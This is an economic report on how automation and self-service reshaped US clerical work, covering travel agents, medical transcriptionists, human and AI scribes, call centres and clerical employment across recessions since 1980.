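Employers' surveys leave out the self-employed, which matters more for travel agents than for most clerical workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook entry, *Travel Agents*, counted 82,800 jobs in 2010, about 14% of them held by the self-employed, while employers reported 67,500 agents the following May. Self-employment would account for roughly three-quarters of the difference. The latest edition of the entry, updated in August 2026, counts 61,500 jobs in 2025, 12% of them held by the self-employed. That leaves about 54,000 employed agents, roughly half as many as in 2003.

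### The agents who remain

The surviving agents mostly handle trips that are expensive or hard to arrange. GAO found that many small agencies had specialised in areas such as cruises or hiking and cycling holidays, and charged their clients for advice. Agents also rebook travellers whose plans go wrong.

Corporate travel was slower to move online. Many companies required their staff to use a particular agency, which could book the company's negotiated fares, handle last-minute changes and track spending. In 2003 employees booked less than 10% of corporate travel online, and some companies forbade this even when the employee found a lower fare.

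Agencies sold 40% of all airline tickets in 2023, or about 735,000 a day, according to ASTA (2025), the agents' trade association. The figure probably includes online agencies. Otherwise, traditional agencies' share would have fallen only six percentage points since 2002, which is hard to believe after so many agents left.

Employed travel agents' median pay rose from $13.05 an hour in 2003 to $24.11 in 2025, an increase of about 5% after inflation. Bookkeeping clerks gained far more as software took over their easier tasks. Travel agents' median annual pay is $50,160, slightly below the $50,980 for all workers. These figures include commissions but leave out self-employed agents, whose earnings may be quite different. The figures also begin after airlines stopped paying standard commissions, so agents may have been better paid in the early 1990s.

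The job still normally requires only a high school diploma, but about a third of the 58,000 agents counted by Data USA's *Travel agents* in 2024 had a bachelor's degree.

### The customer's hours

Travellers now do the travel agent's work of comparing flights, entering passengers' names and noticing when a connection is too short, much as managers keep their own diaries and bank customers photograph their own cheques. The economist Diane Coyle's *Do-it-yourself digital* treats such work as household production, like cooking or laundry.

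She uses a 1965 model by the economist Gary Becker, in which the full price of something includes the time it takes:

full price = money paid + (hours spent × value of an hour).

Suppose an agent charges $40 and the visit takes an hour, while a website charges nothing but takes two hours. If the fare is the same, anybody who values an hour at less than $40 is better off using the website. If the website's fare is $100 lower, the threshold rises to $140, and most people value an hour at less than that. Becker's own example was shaving. Safety razors saved people a trip to the barber, but they didn't raise the productivity of barbershops, because the improvement took place at home.

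Productivity statistics leave out the customer's work because national accounts count the services people sell as production, but not most of the services they provide for themselves. A travel agent's commission is part of GDP (the total value of a country's output), and her time counts as hours worked. When a traveller books his own flight, the figures include neither his time nor the value of his work.

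Shifting work to customers can make an industry look more productive than it is. Suppose an agent spent 30 minutes on each booking, including 20 minutes talking to the client. Booking on a website takes three minutes of staff time and an hour of the customer's. Official output per hour rises tenfold, from two bookings to 20, but the total time staff and customer spend on each booking rises from 50 minutes to 63.

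The real figures show a similar jump but don't show what caused it. Output per hour in travel agencies rose 1.6% a year between 1987 and 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in travel agencies* (2004). From 2002 to 2019, output more than quadrupled while jobs fell by a quarter, so output per job grew by about 11% a year. Better software must account for much of this growth, but some of it comes from work that customers now do unpaid.

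Coyle is more concerned about the opposite error. If booking at home is quicker than visiting an agent, the country has become more productive in a way that GDP can't show. Whether she is right depends on how long people spend booking, which she couldn't determine from the available statistics. In Britain, 46% of adults used the web for travel or accommodation services, but the surveys didn't record how long they spent. She thought booking online almost certainly took less time than going to a shop and queueing. That seems likely for a simple flight, but less so for a holiday that someone compares on six websites, or for a client who used to arrange everything in a five-minute phone call.

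Customers spent their own time booking, but the 2002 commission concluded that they had "benefited greatly" from the changes, according to *Everybody's Flying High* (Cox, 2002). In a 2001 survey by the research firm Forrester, people who booked online said they liked comparing sites and finding a wider range of fares. But people without internet access paid agents' fees and often couldn't get web fares.

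Part of the price advantage of booking online existed only because airlines chose not to offer the same fares through agents. But a website booking also cost an airline about $19 less than an agent's in 2002, so the airline could charge less for the ticket. For a simple trip, the saving and the wider choice were probably worth an hour of the customer's time. Booking for yourself is less worthwhile for complicated trips, and many people still pay an agent to arrange those.

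Software could now also do the booking that customers do for themselves. The Bureau says that AI tools may reduce demand for travel agents by helping people research and book their own trips, and may also speed up agents' administrative and marketing work. It expects the number of travel agents to be almost the same in 2035 as in 2025. The latest job counts are for 2025, too early to show how AI booking agents affected the trade in 2026. An AI agent that only finds and books flights would mainly save customers time and take business from booking websites. To replace the remaining travel agents, it would also have to handle problems during a trip, such as getting a family home after a missed cruise connection.

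## Medical transcriptionists: doctors type, and scribes are hired

American doctors took over typing from medical transcriptionists, and then hospitals hired scribes to do it for them. Travellers, by contrast, mostly still do the booking they took over from travel agents. Of the eight occupations, medical transcription has come closest to returning, though most scribes were not former transcriptionists, and software is now starting to do their job too.

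### Eight cents a line

After seeing a patient, a doctor dictated the findings into a recorder. Shniper (2001), in the government careers article *Medical transcriptionists*, describes the next steps. The transcriptionist listened on a headset, using a foot pedal to pause the recording, and typed the report in a set format. She then returned it for the doctor to sign. She had to know that the ilium is a hip bone and the ileum is part of the small intestine, because the two words sound the same. Experienced transcriptionists also noticed when a doctor had named the wrong drug, and checked with the doctor.

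Large hospitals usually paid by the hour, and transcription companies paid by the line. A standard line had 65 characters and earned the typist 7 to 9 cents. To make the 1999 median of $11.67 an hour at 8 cents a line, she had to type about 146 lines an hour, or about 32 words a minute. Training programmes wanted applicants who could already type 45 words a minute, so she must have spent much of the hour replaying the recording and looking things up.

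No one can say when the occupation was largest. According to AHDI, the transcriptionists' professional association, the official classification of 1980 grouped them with court reporters and stenographers, and they got their own category only later.

### Correcting the software's typing

Shniper reported that the government expected rapid growth in medical transcription jobs up to 2008. An ageing population would have more tests and operations, and insurers and regulators would want records of them. The government expected speech recognition to have little effect, because somebody would still have to correct its mistakes.

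The software spread slowly. In its 2008 handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still associated it mainly with radiology and pathology, where doctors use a fairly standard vocabulary. By August 2026, when the Bureau updated *Medical Transcriptionists*, most transcriptionists were listening to recordings and correcting drafts that software had typed. Shniper was right that people would still have to do this, but a person can correct more reports in a day than she can type.

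The figure for 2016 in this table is again from CareerPlanner, in its *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists*.

| Year | Jobs | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 97,260 (employees only) | $11.67 |
| 2016 | 57,400 | |
| 2025 | 42,000 | $19.43 |
| 2035, projected | 40,200 | |

Medical transcription has lost at least 57% of its jobs since 1999. The true loss is larger, because the 1999 count leaves out the many transcriptionists who were self-employed. The Bureau again underestimated the decline. In 2016 it expected a loss of 2,000 jobs by 2026, but the occupation had lost more than 15,000 by 2025.

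Transcription companies sent some recordings to typists in India and the Philippines, for much the same reasons that other firms sent keying to Barbados. American statistics don't show how many of the lost jobs moved abroad and how many were replaced by software.

Median pay also fell, by about 14% after inflation between 1999 and 2025. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict a rise, since software took over the easier part of the job. Correcting a draft requires as much medical knowledge as typing one, and arguably more attention. Competition from cheaper typists abroad, which the theory doesn't account for, may explain why pay fell instead.

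A change of employer may also explain some of it. About 40% of transcriptionists, or roughly 39,000 people, worked in hospitals in 1999. By 2025 only 11% did, or fewer than 5,000. Another 30% worked in administrative and support services, a category that includes transcription companies and temporary agencies. Median pay there was $33,280 a year, compared with $46,750 in hospitals.

### Doctors at the keyboard

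Electronic health records shifted more of the transcriptionist's work to doctors. Most American hospitals and practices adopted them after 2009, when Congress began paying them to do so. Doctors could now type notes directly into the patient's record or assemble them from templates. They also took on tasks from other staff, such as entering the order for an X-ray they would once have requested aloud.

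Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017), in *Tethered to the EHR*, measured how long all this took at the University of Wisconsin's family medicine clinics. The record system logged every move a user made between its parts. They sorted three years of logs for 142 doctors, more than 118 million entries, into 15 kinds of task. They stopped counting time after 90 seconds without activity. A medical student also followed 14 of the doctors for 63 hours and noted what they did, and the results of the two methods agreed well.

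The doctors spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour day working in electronic health records, including 1.4 hours outside clinic hours. They spent 84 minutes writing notes, another 84 on messages, prescription refills and test results, and 43 entering orders.

Only 28% of these doctors saw patients full-time or nearly so, and Arndt and colleagues scaled up the hours of the rest to reach the 11.4-hour day. After scaling, a doctor who sees patients three days a week and catches up on the other two appears to work impossibly long days. But some of the doctors had gone part-time because of the workload, so the scaled figure may fairly reflect the hours a full-time post would have required.

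*National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) used logs from 200,081 doctors at 396 organisations from November 2021 to April 2022. It stopped counting time after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, doctors spent 5.8 hours in the electronic health record, including 2.3 hours on notes. About 42% of the time in the record fell outside clinic hours. For the same eight hours of appointments, anaesthetists spent 2.5 hours in the record, orthopaedic surgeons 3.3 and infectious disease specialists 8.4.

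This is excellent evidence that doctors spend a lot of time on records, but it doesn't show how much of that time the new systems added. Doctors also had to read paper charts, and dictating notes takes time too. Transcriptionists worked only on notes, so only the logged hours spent on notes could include work they used to do, and dictation would still have taken doctors some of that time.

Some doctors typed even when they had an alternative. The Wisconsin clinics offered transcription or speech recognition to doctors who might benefit, but few of those the student observed used either regularly. Arndt and colleagues also say that notes built from templates are often worse than dictated ones.

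### The scribes

A scribe listens to a doctor's visit with a patient and writes the note, which the doctor then checks and signs. The American Medical Association's *Virtual scribes cut physician EHR burdens by 16%* describes three versions of the job. Some scribes work in the room, some listen by telephone and type during the visit, and some get a recording and write the note within 24 hours. This last version is very nearly medical transcription again, except that the recording is of a conversation and the scribe has to decide what belongs in the note.

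Nobody has a reliable count of scribes. O*NET's job description, *Medical Transcriptionists*, lists "Medical Scribe" and "Scribe" among the titles that transcriptionists report. If the official surveys also count scribes as transcriptionists, some of the 42,000 jobs in 2025 were scribes' jobs, and transcription itself has shrunk more than the table shows. If employers report scribes under another heading, such as medical assistants, these figures don't include them. Either way, too few scribes were counted in this category to stop its decline.

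Even hospitals that had scribes often used them sparingly. In a study of more than 198,000 visits to four emergency departments, human scribes were present at 8% of visits (Mass General Brigham, *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden*, 2026).

In that study, a human scribe saved the doctor about 3.3 minutes per note. According to the American Medical Association's article, the burden of electronic record-keeping fell by 16% for 144 doctors at two Boston hospitals when they had remote scribes. *Scribe Impacts on Provider Experience, Operations, and Teaching* compared academic emergency departments before and after scribes arrived. Doctors there reported spending 36% less time on documentation, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research.

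It is less clear whether doctors with scribes see more patients. The best test is a randomised pilot in the US veterans' health system, reported in *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity*. Productivity fell everywhere during the pilot, but it fell less in clinics that got scribes, which recorded 8.5 more visits per full-time doctor in cardiology and 12.5 more in orthopaedics, relative to the comparison clinics. Yet the number of patients each doctor saw in a day did not change. Both results can be true only if doctors with scribes held clinics on more days, and it is not obvious why scribes would cause that. Mass General Brigham also found no gain in emergency doctors' hourly productivity.

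Doctors liked having scribes. In *Medical Scribes in an Orthopedic Sports Medicine Clinic Improve Productivity*, surgeons rated whether they had time to teach that day. The average was 2.0 out of 5 without a scribe and 4.1 with one. With a scribe, they also reached their patients three minutes sooner, though still 15 minutes late. The paper cites a randomised trial of remote scribes in foot and ankle surgery, where surgeons with a scribe reported spending 14 minutes with each patient and those without one 11.4, but the patients' ratings did not differ.

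There is therefore strong evidence that scribes are a relief to doctors, but only weak evidence that they let a hospital treat more people. Much of the evidence of relief comes from doctors' own reports, and those doctors knew whether they had a scribe.

### Who got the jobs

Scribes are often students hoping to get into medical, nursing or similar programmes. UVA Health says it trains undergraduates to work as scribes in the University of Virginia's emergency department, and a separate group to support the clinics. Transcriptionists, by contrast, typically pay for a certificate course of up to a year before they start work.

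The government publishes no separate wage for scribes, so their pay can't be compared exactly. Students who want clinical experience for their applications have a reason to accept less than someone who wants to make a living from the work. They also leave when they are admitted. For them the job leads to a profession, whereas the promotions Shniper listed for transcriptionists were supervising, teaching, consulting and working from home, or further training as a medical coder or records administrator.

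Transcriptionists knew the medical vocabulary and could presumably have learned to be scribes. But many worked from home at irregular hours, and a scribe in an emergency department has to be on site for the whole shift. Remote scribing would have suited them better. Many would probably have found it easier to become medical secretaries, one of the few secretarial jobs still growing. Nobody appears to have tracked how many transcriptionists made either change, but hospitals that recruit scribes from universities were clearly not trying to hire transcriptionists.

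Employers hired scribes to write up doctors' notes, but the transcriptionist's job did not come back, and most transcriptionists who had lost their jobs probably gained nothing from this.

### The price of a doctor's hour

Most managers never got their typists back, even though Sassone had calculated that firms would save money by giving managers more clerical help. A doctor's time costs more than most managers' time, so it is easier to justify paying someone to save it.

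Suppose an emergency doctor writes 20 notes in an eight-hour shift. If a scribe saves 3.3 minutes on each, as at Mass General Brigham, the doctor gains 66 minutes. A scribe who costs the hospital $20 an hour costs $160 for the shift. (The costs are invented.) The scribe is worth hiring if the doctor's time costs more than about $145 an hour. At $200 an hour, the hospital gains $60 a shift. If the scribe saved the same amount of time for a manager at $80 an hour, the hospital would lose $72 a shift.

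The 66 minutes are a real gain only if the doctor does something useful with them. Here hospitals had another advantage over ordinary offices, because they can charge for an extra patient, while a manager who saves an hour on expense forms has nothing similar to sell. *Impact of a medical scribe on clinical efficiency and quality*, a University of Chicago study, notes that doctors in earlier scribe schemes had to see more patients in return for the help, and that their employers changed their appointment schedules accordingly.

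American insurers also pay partly according to what the record shows the doctor did, so a fuller note can justify a larger bill for the same visit. In the academic emergency departments, scribes raised productivity mainly by increasing billing units per hour and per patient, and had only modest effects on how quickly patients moved through. Billing units also rose in the veterans' pilot. Some of the increase may be payment for work that doctors had always done but not written down.

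Finally, a doctor can't just write less. A manager without a secretary can answer a letter in one line or neglect the filing, usually without consequences. But a medical record has to meet the requirements of insurers, regulators and perhaps a court, and the next doctor relies on it. The doctor also has to write it with a patient in the room who expects to be looked at, which Sassone's managers didn't have to do.

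### Software in the examining room

Software known in the medical literature as an ambient AI scribe is now taking over the scribe's work. It records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts a note. Older speech recognition required the doctor to dictate and a transcriptionist to edit the result. With an AI scribe, the doctor also does the editing, which was the last task left to many transcriptionists.

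Two randomised trials give the best evidence on how much time AI scribes save. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports one funded by the University of California, Los Angeles. It assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla or their usual methods for two months from November 2024. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026) reports the other, at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All 66 clinicians in that trial got the software, and they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial.

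Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a third study, which was much larger but not randomised. The study followed clinicians at five American hospitals for more than two years and compared those who adopted the software with colleagues who didn't.

| Study | Clinicians | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, randomised | 238 | Nabla −9.5%; DAX −1.7%, which could be chance |
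| Wisconsin, randomised | 66 | −21 minutes a day |
| Five hospitals, observational | over 1,800 users, 6,770 others | −16 minutes a day (−10%) |

These savings are modest for software that is supposed to write the note, partly because doctors often didn't use it. In Los Angeles they turned it on for about a third of visits. At the five hospitals only 32% of adopters used it for more than half of their visits, and those who did saved three times as much documentation time. It may have suited those doctors best, so the others might not save as much by using it more.

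Doctors also have to read the drafts. In the Los Angeles trial, they reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event. The trial ended almost two years ago, in January 2025, and the software may have improved since.

Its effect on exhaustion looks larger than its effect on time. Burnout scores fell by 20% in Wisconsin, and clinicians there did 30 minutes less work outside working hours. Their professional fulfilment also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, according to Consultant360. The Los Angeles doctors also reported less stress and exhaustion. At the five hospitals, however, users and non-users did not differ significantly in how long they spent in the record after hours. All these doctors knew whether they had the software, which could have affected how they answered questions about burnout. Still, writing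 a note from memory in the evening is probably more tiring than correcting one, even if it takes only a few minutes longer.

Hospitals don't earn much from the time saved. Clinicians at the five hospitals each saw one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in $167 a month per clinician. That may or may not cover the subscription.

Human scribes still save more time. In the emergency departments at Mass General Brigham, AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes a note, about half as much as human scribes, and wrote longer notes. This comparison was retrospective, so the two kinds of scribe may have worked with different doctors on different cases. But a hospital will also compare costs. In the example above, saving 1.6 minutes on each of 20 notes is worth about $107 at $200 an hour. If the software costs $10 a shift, the hospital gains $97, compared with $60 from the human scribe. Even at $80 an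 hour, the software would be worth buying, while the human scribe cost more than the time saved was worth.

Wisconsin's health system expanded from the trial's 66 licences to more than 600. There is much less evidence about scribes' own jobs, and the clearest example comes from a student newspaper. The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va. Health cuts scribe hours as AI documentation tools expand* (2026) reports that the University of Virginia's emergency department reduced or eliminated some undergraduate scribes' shifts in a new schedule that began on 15 September. One department can't show a national trend, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the software caused the cuts. Many of the university's physicians defended the scribe programme as an education that would be hard to replace with AI. That argument supports keeping some places for future doctors, but it wouldn't help people who want to type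 for a living.

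## Clerical work as a whole: which jobs shrank, which grew, and what recoveries brought back

Hospitals hired scribes to do transcriptionists' work, but most of the scribes were not former transcriptionists. Clerical work as a whole changed in a similar way. The United States has about as many clerical workers as it did in 1980, or somewhat more by the old definitions, although the total workforce is two-thirds larger. Far fewer of them are secretaries, typists or data-entry keyers, and far more answer customers' questions or handle patients' appointments and insurance.

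### Forty-five years of clerical jobs

Most of the 1980 figures in this table are census counts from Hunt and Hunt. The later figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys of employers and from household surveys. Figures marked "about" are rounded, and the latest figures are for 2023 or 2024 unless another year is given.

| Occupation (thousands) | Near 1980 | Near 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
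| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3,871 | 3,500 (2004) | 2,100 (2024) |
| Typists and word processors | 701 | 257 | 40 (2025) |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,828 | about 1,700 | 1,170 (2024) |
| Bank tellers | 495 | 527 (2002) | 339 (2025) |
| Data-entry keyers | 378 | 377 (2002) | 127 (2025) |
| File clerks | 278 | about 300 | under 100 |
| Telephone and switchboard operators | about 300 | about 160 | under 50 |
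| General office clerks | 1,649 | about 2,700 | about 2,500 |
| Billing clerks | no comparable count | about 500 | over 400 |
| Receptionists | about 600 (1983) | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Medical secretaries | counted as secretaries | about 300 | about 800 |
| Customer service representatives | no such category | about 1,900 | about 2,800 |
| All clerical occupations | 16,851 | 18,410 (1998) | 16,444 (2025) |

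The surveys differ too much for small changes to be meaningful, but the large changes are clear. Since about 2000, the first five occupations have lost roughly 2.6 million jobs. Customer service representatives and medical secretaries have gained about 1.4 million, a little over half as many. The number of receptionists has held steady, perhaps because someone still has to greet visitors, while the number of billing clerks has fallen slightly.

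Computers created the job of computer operator. There were 375,000 computer equipment operators in 1998, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, almost as many as in 1980. The Bureau no longer lists them as a separate occupation.

The totals are hard to compare because the household survey adopted new categories between the two dates. The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 25 years and over*. The bureau's *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* calls the 2003 change "a complete break in comparability". Statisticians moved teachers' aides and insurance adjusters out of the clerical group that year, and moved stock clerks out in 2020. Together these occupations now have about three million workers.

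If the clerical group had kept its 1980 share of employment, 17.3%, it would have had about 28 million workers in 2025. It had 16.4 million, or 10% of all jobs. Adding the three occupations back would raise that to between 19 and 20 million, still eight or nine million short.

Women account for most of the decline. About 13 million women had clerical jobs in 1980 and 11.6 million did in 2025, although many more women were working by then. Their share of clerical jobs fell from 77% to 70%. Now 15% of employed women do clerical work, compared with roughly a third in 1980.

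The work has also moved to different employers. In 2023 local government, excluding schools and hospitals, had more than 960,000 office and administrative support jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Banks and other lenders had 842,450, and doctors' offices had 759,630.

### From switchboard to call centre

Automatic switching removed most of the need for operators on local calls before the Second World War, but long-distance calls and company switchboards still needed them. The United States had about 420,000 telephone operators in 1970. Callers then began dialling more long-distance numbers themselves, and companies gave employees direct lines. By 1983 the number of operators had fallen to about 244,000.

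The operators who remained at the telephone companies mostly handled calls that somebody else had to pay for. In 1992 AT&T introduced speech recognition for these calls. A recording asked the caller to choose the type of call by saying one of five phrases, such as "collect" or "calling card". The software could recognise the phrase even if the caller added other words. For a collect call, it recorded the caller's name, rang the other person, played the name and asked for a yes or no to accepting the charge.

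AT&T announced that the system would replace up to a third of its 18,000 long-distance operators. It was one of the first large uses of speech recognition, and it worked partly because the software had to recognise only a few words. But nearly half of the operator jobs lost since 1970 had disappeared by 1983, so speech recognition sped up a decline that direct dialling had started. Mobile phones and cheap calls later removed most of the reasons for calling collect.

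The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2002-12* forecast that telephone operators, excluding those on company switchboards, would lose another 28,000 jobs, more than half of those left in 2002. Only a few thousand remain today.

Meanwhile, firms were hiring people to answer calls from customers. AT&T introduced toll-free numbers in 1967, which let customers anywhere in the country call a firm at its expense. From the early 1970s, automatic call distributors put callers in a queue and sent each one to the next free employee. A firm could then answer all its calls from one large room in a place with low wages. Once customers' records were on a screen, whoever answered the call could also deal with the request.

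The 1980 census had no category for customer service representatives, but by 2000 there were about 1.9 million of them. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work* (2022) attributes more recent growth in information and record clerk jobs to the expansion of professional and business services and the need for customer service.

Call-centre representatives answer the telephone all day, as operators did, but they handle the caller's request themselves instead of connecting the caller to somebody else. Their tasks have more in common with those of bank tellers, travel agents and insurance clerks. Call centres are therefore one of the main places where people are again paid to do such work, though usually for a different employer or in a different town.

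From the late 1990s American firms moved many customer calls to India and the Philippines. Philippine firms that do office work for foreign clients, including answering calls, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024. Some firms brought calls back. In 2003, for example, Dell returned support for some business customers to the United States after complaints about its Indian call centre. Offshoring slowed the growth in the number of American customer service representatives, but the number still rose through the 2000s.

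### Chatbots and rehiring

Chatbots may now be reducing clerical employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has identified 18 occupations, with about ten million jobs in all, as exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and certain types of secretaries and salespeople led the losses, and several of these occupations had heavy losses for a second year.

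A fall of 0.2% is only about 20,000 jobs, which hardly fits the headline. The fall is so small because the 18 occupations include medical secretaries, whose growth partly offset larger losses in the others. These figures don't establish how many of those losses AI caused. They end in May 2025, so they exclude any effects of chatbots that firms have introduced since.

Some firms have cut customer service staff and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had paid too much attention to cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again. That July the Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 jobs because of a new voice bot. In August, after staff and their union pointed out that calls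 were increasing, the bank reversed the decision and apologised.

These reversals restored few jobs, despite the attention they attracted. Klarna later raised its estimate of the chatbot's work to the equivalent of 853 agents, and it wanted its new recruits to work flexibly from home, on terms more like a ride-hailing driver's than an employee's. Other firms have not reversed their cuts. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had used AI to help cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. As with postal keying, firms still need people to handle the exceptions, but far fewer than before.

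### Did clerical jobs used to come back after recessions?

In *Jobless Recoveries*, a plain-language version of their research for the think tank Third Way, Siu and Jaimovich (2015) wrote that routine jobs recovered after the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s but not after those since 1991. Routine jobs include factory work as well as clerical work, but a popular account applies the pattern to clerical jobs specifically. The New Republic gave a version of that account in its article on secretaries, based on *Jobless Recoveries*.

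The two economists used the monthly household survey from 1967 onwards. They divided occupations into routine jobs, which include both office support and factory production, and two kinds of nonroutine job, one including programmers and the other janitors. They then calculated the share of adults in each kind of job and aligned the figures at the month each recession ended.

Total employment per head began to rise about four months after the end of the 1970, 1975 and 1982 recessions, but took 21 months on average after those of 1991, 2001 and 2009. Routine jobs accounted for the difference. For example, routine employment per head fell 4.5% by the end of the 2001 recession and another 3% in the next two years, while nonroutine employment was essentially flat.

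Routine employment per head fell by about 29% between 1990 and 2013, and nearly 90% of the fall happened within 12-month windows around recessions. Siu and Jaimovich report that the number of office and administrative support workers fell by 10% over 20 years, while the working-age population grew by 25%. Employment per head in these jobs therefore fell by 28%, about as much as in routine jobs overall.

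In the earlier recessions, however, clerical jobs held up better than routine jobs in general. Hunt and Hunt found that recessions cut production jobs but usually only slowed the growth of clerical ones. Clerical employment kept rising in the 1975 recession even as total employment fell. Apart from an anomaly in the data for 1971, clerical employment fell only once between 1958 and 1984, from 1981 to 1982. Clerical work therefore had hardly any losses to recover from, and the jobs that disappeared and came back in the 1970s must have been mainly factory jobs.

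Clerical jobs recovered from the decline of 1981–82, and by the late 1990s the total was well above its 1980 level. The record after the 1990–91 recession is mixed, since the number of clerical workers in 1998 was roughly the same as in 1990 despite years of economic growth.

The claim fits the years after 2001 best. Women lost 865,000 administrative support jobs between 2001 and 2007, according to The New Republic, though that figure is uncertain because the categories changed in 2003. They lost another 1.6 million between 2007 and 2013. In the first two years after the recession ended in June 2009, the economy gained 524,000 jobs while women lost 925,000 in administrative support. Men held about a quarter of these jobs in 2007 but had lost only 95,000 by 2013. That suggests the cuts fell much more on secretaries and bookkeepers than on dispatchers and mail carriers.

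### Recessions or a steady decline?

The timing is consistent with firms automating in recessions, but a steady decline can produce the same pattern. Firms may well do some of their automating in recessions, since Sassone saw them cut support staff whenever business was bad.

Suppose software removes 2% of clerical jobs every year. In a good year, business growth adds 2%, so the number of clerks doesn't change. In a recession year, the fall in business removes another 4%, and the number drops by 6%. The next year, business recovers and adds 4%, but the number rises by only 2%. A chart would show job losses only in the recession, followed by an incomplete recovery, even though software removed jobs at the same rate throughout.

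Secretarial jobs disappeared even outside recessions. Between 1997 and 1998 the number of secretaries, stenographers and typists fell by 93,000, or 2.5%, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Total employment grew by 1.5% that year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2001). Other clerical jobs grew by about 142,000, so clerical employment as a whole still rose.

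Other countries had the same computers, so their recoveries can help test whether technology made jobs slower to return. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. They rated 28 industries by how routine their work was and compared how quickly jobs returned before and after 1985. In the United States, recent recoveries were slower, especially in routine industries, much as Jaimovich and Siu had found. In the developed countries as a whole, output recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly, and routine industries did no worse than before.

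This is good evidence that computers don't automatically cause jobless recoveries. It is weaker evidence about clerks, because Graetz and Michaels compared industries, and secretaries work in all of them. If every industry cut its secretaries at the same rate, their method wouldn't detect it. As a partial exception, industries that used more computing and communications equipment added jobs more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second.

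Recoveries may also have slowed because American women were no longer joining the workforce as quickly. NBER's *Employment Growth and Rising Women's Labor Force Participation* (2019) summarises research by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, who attribute much of the slowdown to this. In earlier recoveries, women were entering work in large numbers anyway, which raised total employment. Albanesi (2025), in *Changing Business Cycles*, reached a similar conclusion using an economic model that treats men and women separately. According to the American Economic Association, if women's hours had kept growing as they did before 1993, total hours worked would have fallen by about a third less in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09.

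This could explain why total employment recovered slowly, but not why clerical jobs fell while others grew. Causation may also run partly the other way, since clerical work was the largest source of jobs for women entering the workforce and its decline may have discouraged some women from looking for work.

### After 2020

The pandemic recession was very short, and total employment was back above its pre-recession level within about two and a half years. Clerical workers shared only partly in this recovery. Banks never rehired their tellers, and travel agencies regained about three-quarters of the jobs they had lost. The number of full-time office and administrative support workers rose from 12.5 million in 2021 to 12.8 million in 2025, an increase of under 3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

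The Conference Board counted more than two million office and administrative jobs lost between 2016 and 2021. Some of this drop may be due to stock clerks being removed from the category, and 2021 was still a pandemic year. The Board also made a more reliable comparison of two five-year periods, in which the number of financial clerks fell by 10.3% and secretaries by 8.7% between 2012–16 and 2017–21.

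In the household survey, clerical employment then rose by 649,000 in 2025, or 4%, three times as fast as total employment. Men accounted for more than half of the gain. If the figure is right, this is the largest comeback in years, but there are reasons to doubt it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updated its population estimates in January 2025, and the government shutdown left it with no data for October. The monthly figures are also erratic. The Bureau's *Employment Level* (2026) series shows an implausible fall of 758,000 clerical workers between November and December 2025. Clerical employment was 16.4 million in February 2026, the same as the average for 2025.

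The industries that employ many office workers have had no such comeback. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports figures from Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. These industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. Their employment peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9% by early 2026, while their output kept growing. Other private employment rose 4.1% over the same period.

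These industries also employ lawyers, programmers and consultants, so the figures don't measure clerical work alone. They do show that employers can shrink an office workforce for three years without a recession. The decline started too early for AI to be the original cause. Axios suggests that firms first cut back after hiring too many people in 2021 and 2022, then found they could manage with fewer, and only later began to cut jobs because of AI or in expectation of it.

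The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects clerical employment to fall between 2024 and 2034, but it still expects about two million openings a year because so many clerks retire or move to other occupations. Most of the decline could therefore happen through attrition.

### The forecasts of the 1980s

Economists argued about how computers would affect clerical jobs before most offices had one on every desk. Leontief and Duchin, of New York University, made the best-known pessimistic forecast. In their scenario of rapid automation, clerical work would fall from almost 18% of American jobs in 1978 to about 11% in 2000. David Roessner of the Georgia Institute of Technology also expected office automation to have a large effect in banking and insurance.

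The Bureau of Labor Statistics was more optimistic. According to Hunt and Hunt, it expected clerical jobs to grow at about the average rate for all jobs between 1982 and 1995. It thought that individual industries would need slightly fewer clerks per hundred workers, but that the industries with the most clerks would grow fastest. Matthew Drennan of Columbia University, who studied six industries, was closer to the Bureau's view than to Leontief and Duchin's.

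Hunt and Hunt agreed with the optimists. They found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly, and thought it extremely hard to believe that these jobs would grow much more slowly than others over the next decade.

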